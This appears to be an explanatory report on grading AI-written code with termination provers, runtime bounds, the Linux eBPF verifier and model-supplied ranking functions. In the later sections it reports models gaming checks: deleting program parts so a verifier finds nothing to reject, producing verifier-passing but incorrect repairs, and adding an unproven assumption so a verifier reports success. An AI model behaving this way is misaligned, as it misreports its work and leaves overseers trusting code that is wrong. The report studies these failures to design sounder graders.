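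Tests with a time limit would catch the problem only if they included an input where a is large and b is small. They measure actual speed and always give a result, but the result depends on the machine and the chosen inputs. A model trained on a fixed set of tests might also learn to handle those inputs as special cases.

Tools such as KoAT can infer running-time bounds that cover every input. The division loop makes at most *a* passes, so its bound is linear. As with the loop that counts to 2^60, the growth rate alone doesn't show whether the code is fast enough, so the grader needs to put the largest allowed inputs into the formula. If the task limits *a* to a million, the loop takes about a millisecond and the simple method is fine.

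A bound on running time has the same weakness as a termination proof when used as a training target, because the tool may not find one. Even if it does, the bound may be loose, which could make the grader penalise fast code.

Combining the two methods may work better. The grader can use the formula to choose the inputs that should take longest, then run the program on them. For the division loop, it would choose the largest a, and the program would time out. A loose bound would do no harm, because the program would finish quickly.

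### How often generated code fails to stop

There is little direct evidence on how often AI-written code contains infinite loops. *Dynamic Code Orchestration* (2024) calls them "clearly the greatest problem" in running ChatGPT's answers to simple Python exercises, and reports adding a timeout to deal with them. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) lists infinite loops as a separate type of error.

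Timeouts are better documented, and their frequency varies with the tasks:

- In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), only one of 314 failed solutions by GPT-4o and Claude exceeded the time limit.
- In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), fewer than 2% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench collection led to any timeout with GPT-4o-mini, although the limit was 0.3 seconds per input or less.
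- In *OJBench* (2025), a collection of harder contest problems, exceeding the time limit was the most common error, and models struggled to fix it when told about it.
- In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), timeouts made up 30.2% of failed test cases on problems with a known polynomial-time solution. Two mid-sized Gemma models timed out on 60–70% of their failed cases, while stronger models rarely did.

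Most of these timeouts probably come from slow programs rather than infinite loops. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* attributes them mainly to exponential-time searches, and *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) describes timeouts as correct code with an inefficient algorithm. A termination prover would correctly pass such programs, so it wouldn't help with the more common problem.

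Tests miss infinite loops that only certain inputs trigger, so the true rate of non-termination could be higher than test results suggest. Researchers could estimate a minimum by running provers on generated programs that have already passed their tests and counting the confirmed infinite runs.

Whether a prover is worth running depends on how many of the programs it checks can run forever. Suppose one in 1,000 can, and the prover detects 60% of those. On average, it would have to analyse about 1,700 programs to find one. At 40 seconds each, that takes almost 19 hours of processor time. This might be worthwhile for code that controls a server, but probably not for programming exercises.

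### A gate in the Linux kernel

Linux already blocks eBPF programs unless it can show that they finish. These programs are small extensions that run inside the kernel to process network traffic, monitor the system or schedule tasks. An endless loop there could hang the whole machine, so the kernel's verifier rejects any program it can't prove safe, in effect counting "unknown" as a fail.

The verifier doesn't search for a ranking function. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), it first checks the program's control flow and then executes every path symbolically. It usually follows a loop pass by pass until the loop ends, and it gives up after processing a million instructions. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* describes how the rules have changed:

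| Linux version | Loops that a program can use |
|---|---|
| Before 5.3 | None, so the compiler has to write out the body a fixed number of times |
| 5.3 | Loops that the verifier can follow to the end within its budget |
| 5.13 | A helper function that visits each element of a map, a kernel data structure |
| 5.17 | The helper `bpf_loop`, which makes at most about 8 million passes |
| 6.4 | Iterators over a range of numbers, which the verifier can check without following every pass |

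The later options guarantee termination by design. With an iterator, for example, the kernel supplies the next number and must eventually signal that none are left. The verifier then only has to check that the loop body is safe.

#### Good programs that the verifier refused

Consider a loop that scans the contents of a network packet. The packet's length is a 16-bit number, so the loop makes at most 65,535 passes and clearly stops. But following all of them can use up the verifier's budget. eBPF Docs suggests limiting the scan, which could look like this:

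```c
int len = ip->tot_len;
int limit = len < 100 ? len : 100;
for (int k = 0; k < limit; k++) { /* examine byte k */ }
```

The new loop passes, but it ignores everything after the first 100 bytes. According to the documentation, this is usually enough, but it would not be enough for a program that looks for an attack anywhere in the packet.

In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 72 code changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier. All the original programs were safe. In 27 cases, the developers had to simplify a program or split it up because it exceeded the verifier's limits. One system that speeds up the Memcached database needed only two eBPF programs in principle, but its developers had to divide them into seven. Many of the other changes dealt with pointers or compiler output and had nothing to do with termination.

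In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections and found that 44 involved correct source code. The other 191 involved real bugs, none of which they attributed to loops. Their cases came mainly from developers' questions, bug reports and kernel tests, so the proportions may not apply to new programs.

Changing the verifier can also change the verdicts. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presents a method that calculates how variables change from one loop iteration to the next. With this method, the verifier needs two visits instead of 1,000 for a simple loop from 0 to 1,000. In preliminary tests on 6,705 programs, the method at least halved the work for 89 of the 382 most complex ones, but 38 previously accepted programs no longer passed. A grader should therefore use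 the same prover version throughout an experiment.

Jia and colleagues propose a different solution, Rex, which drops the separate verifier, requires extensions to be written in safe Rust, and uses a timer to stop any that run too long. A reader commenting on LWN's *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (2018) had suggested something similar, arguing that a program that takes an hour is "just as unsafe" as one that never ends. A timer allows any loop and can stop slow ones as well as endless ones, but it acts only once the program is running.

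#### When AI writes for the verifier

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, used GPT-5.5 to write Linux schedulers, the code that decides which task runs next. Of the 69 attempts in a selection of runs, 12 failed to compile or to pass the verifier, 33 passed but were too slow, and 24 met all the requirements. The model worked from a fixed project template and got feedback after each failure, so these rates don't apply to code it writes without help.

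Zhang and colleagues also describe two problems with models that repeatedly try to fix a rejected program. Some keep adding unnecessary checks, which slow the scheduler down. Others remove important parts of the program so that the verifier finds nothing to reject. The researchers don't report how often either happens, but one would expect the second when a grader rewards only a proof.

Zheng and colleagues found that a repair can pass the verifier and still be incorrect. They gave models 75 rejected programs to repair and also tested whether each repair behaved correctly. GLM 5.2 produced 64 repairs that passed the verifier, but 36 of them failed the behaviour tests. A grader that checked only the verifier's verdict would have accepted all 64. The study didn't involve training, and its tasks weren't mainly about loops.

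GLM 5.2 correctly repaired 28 programs on the first attempt when given the verifier's log, and 38 when given a message that showed where the program had lost the fact needed for the proof.

### Asking for a ranking function

A grader could give the model a clearer task by requiring a ranking function for each loop. The prover then only has to check a proof, which is usually easier than finding one. For a loop that adds 2 to i while n > i, the model would submit n − i, and the grader would add the checks:

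```c
while (n > i) {
    long long old = (long long)n - i;
    assert(old >= 0);
    i = i + 2;
    assert((long long)n - i < old);
}
```

The wider type `long long` prevents the measure itself from overflowing. If the model wrote `n != i` by mistake, the first assertion would fail at n = 7 and i = 8, where the measure is −1. The model would get these values as a counterexample, which is much more useful than "unknown". RAINFALL uses similar checks, but it asks a model for the ranking function after the program is finished.

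*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes the same division of work for the Linux kernel. A tool outside the kernel would find the loop invariants and write them into a certificate. The kernel would check each step without searching for invariants or running an SMT solver. An early prototype handles some eBPF programs, including ones with loops.

Strong models can already write many proofs of this kind. Ma and colleagues removed the invariants, termination measures and other proof annotations from Dafny programs and had models restore them. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 95.4% of the held-out programs, which were mostly textbook algorithms and small libraries. The rate for ordinary C code could be lower.

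The checker can still fail on a correct ranking function, especially if the loop is nonlinear or the proof needs an invariant. The model could submit invariants too, provided the grader checks them the same way. To avoid extra work on simple loops, the grader could run an automatic prover first and ask for a ranking function only if the verdict is "unknown".

The grader also has to prevent the model from bypassing the check. In one of Ma and colleagues' training tasks, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model detected this and added an assumption that the verifier accepted without proof. The verifier reported success, but a separate check caught the assumption. Their grader subtracts 3 points for such assumptions and 1 for changing the specification, which includes deleting a required termination measure. In C, the grader should insert the assertions itself and reject any submitted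 measure that changes the program's variables.

Asking the model for a ranking function doesn't solve the problem of step counters. For the capped Collatz loop, the model could submit 100 − steps, and the termination proof would be valid. Only a test or a specification of the correct result would reveal the wrong answer for n = 27.

The reward for a proof should therefore be small. Suppose a program that passes its tests scores 1 with a checked ranking function and 0.8 without one. If the natural version of a program has a 95% chance of passing but no proof, its average score is 0.76. A version with a proof scores higher if its chance of passing is above 76%, so training could favour code that is wrong much more often. If passing without a proof scored 0.95 instead, the version with a proof would need a chance of passing above about 90% to score higher.
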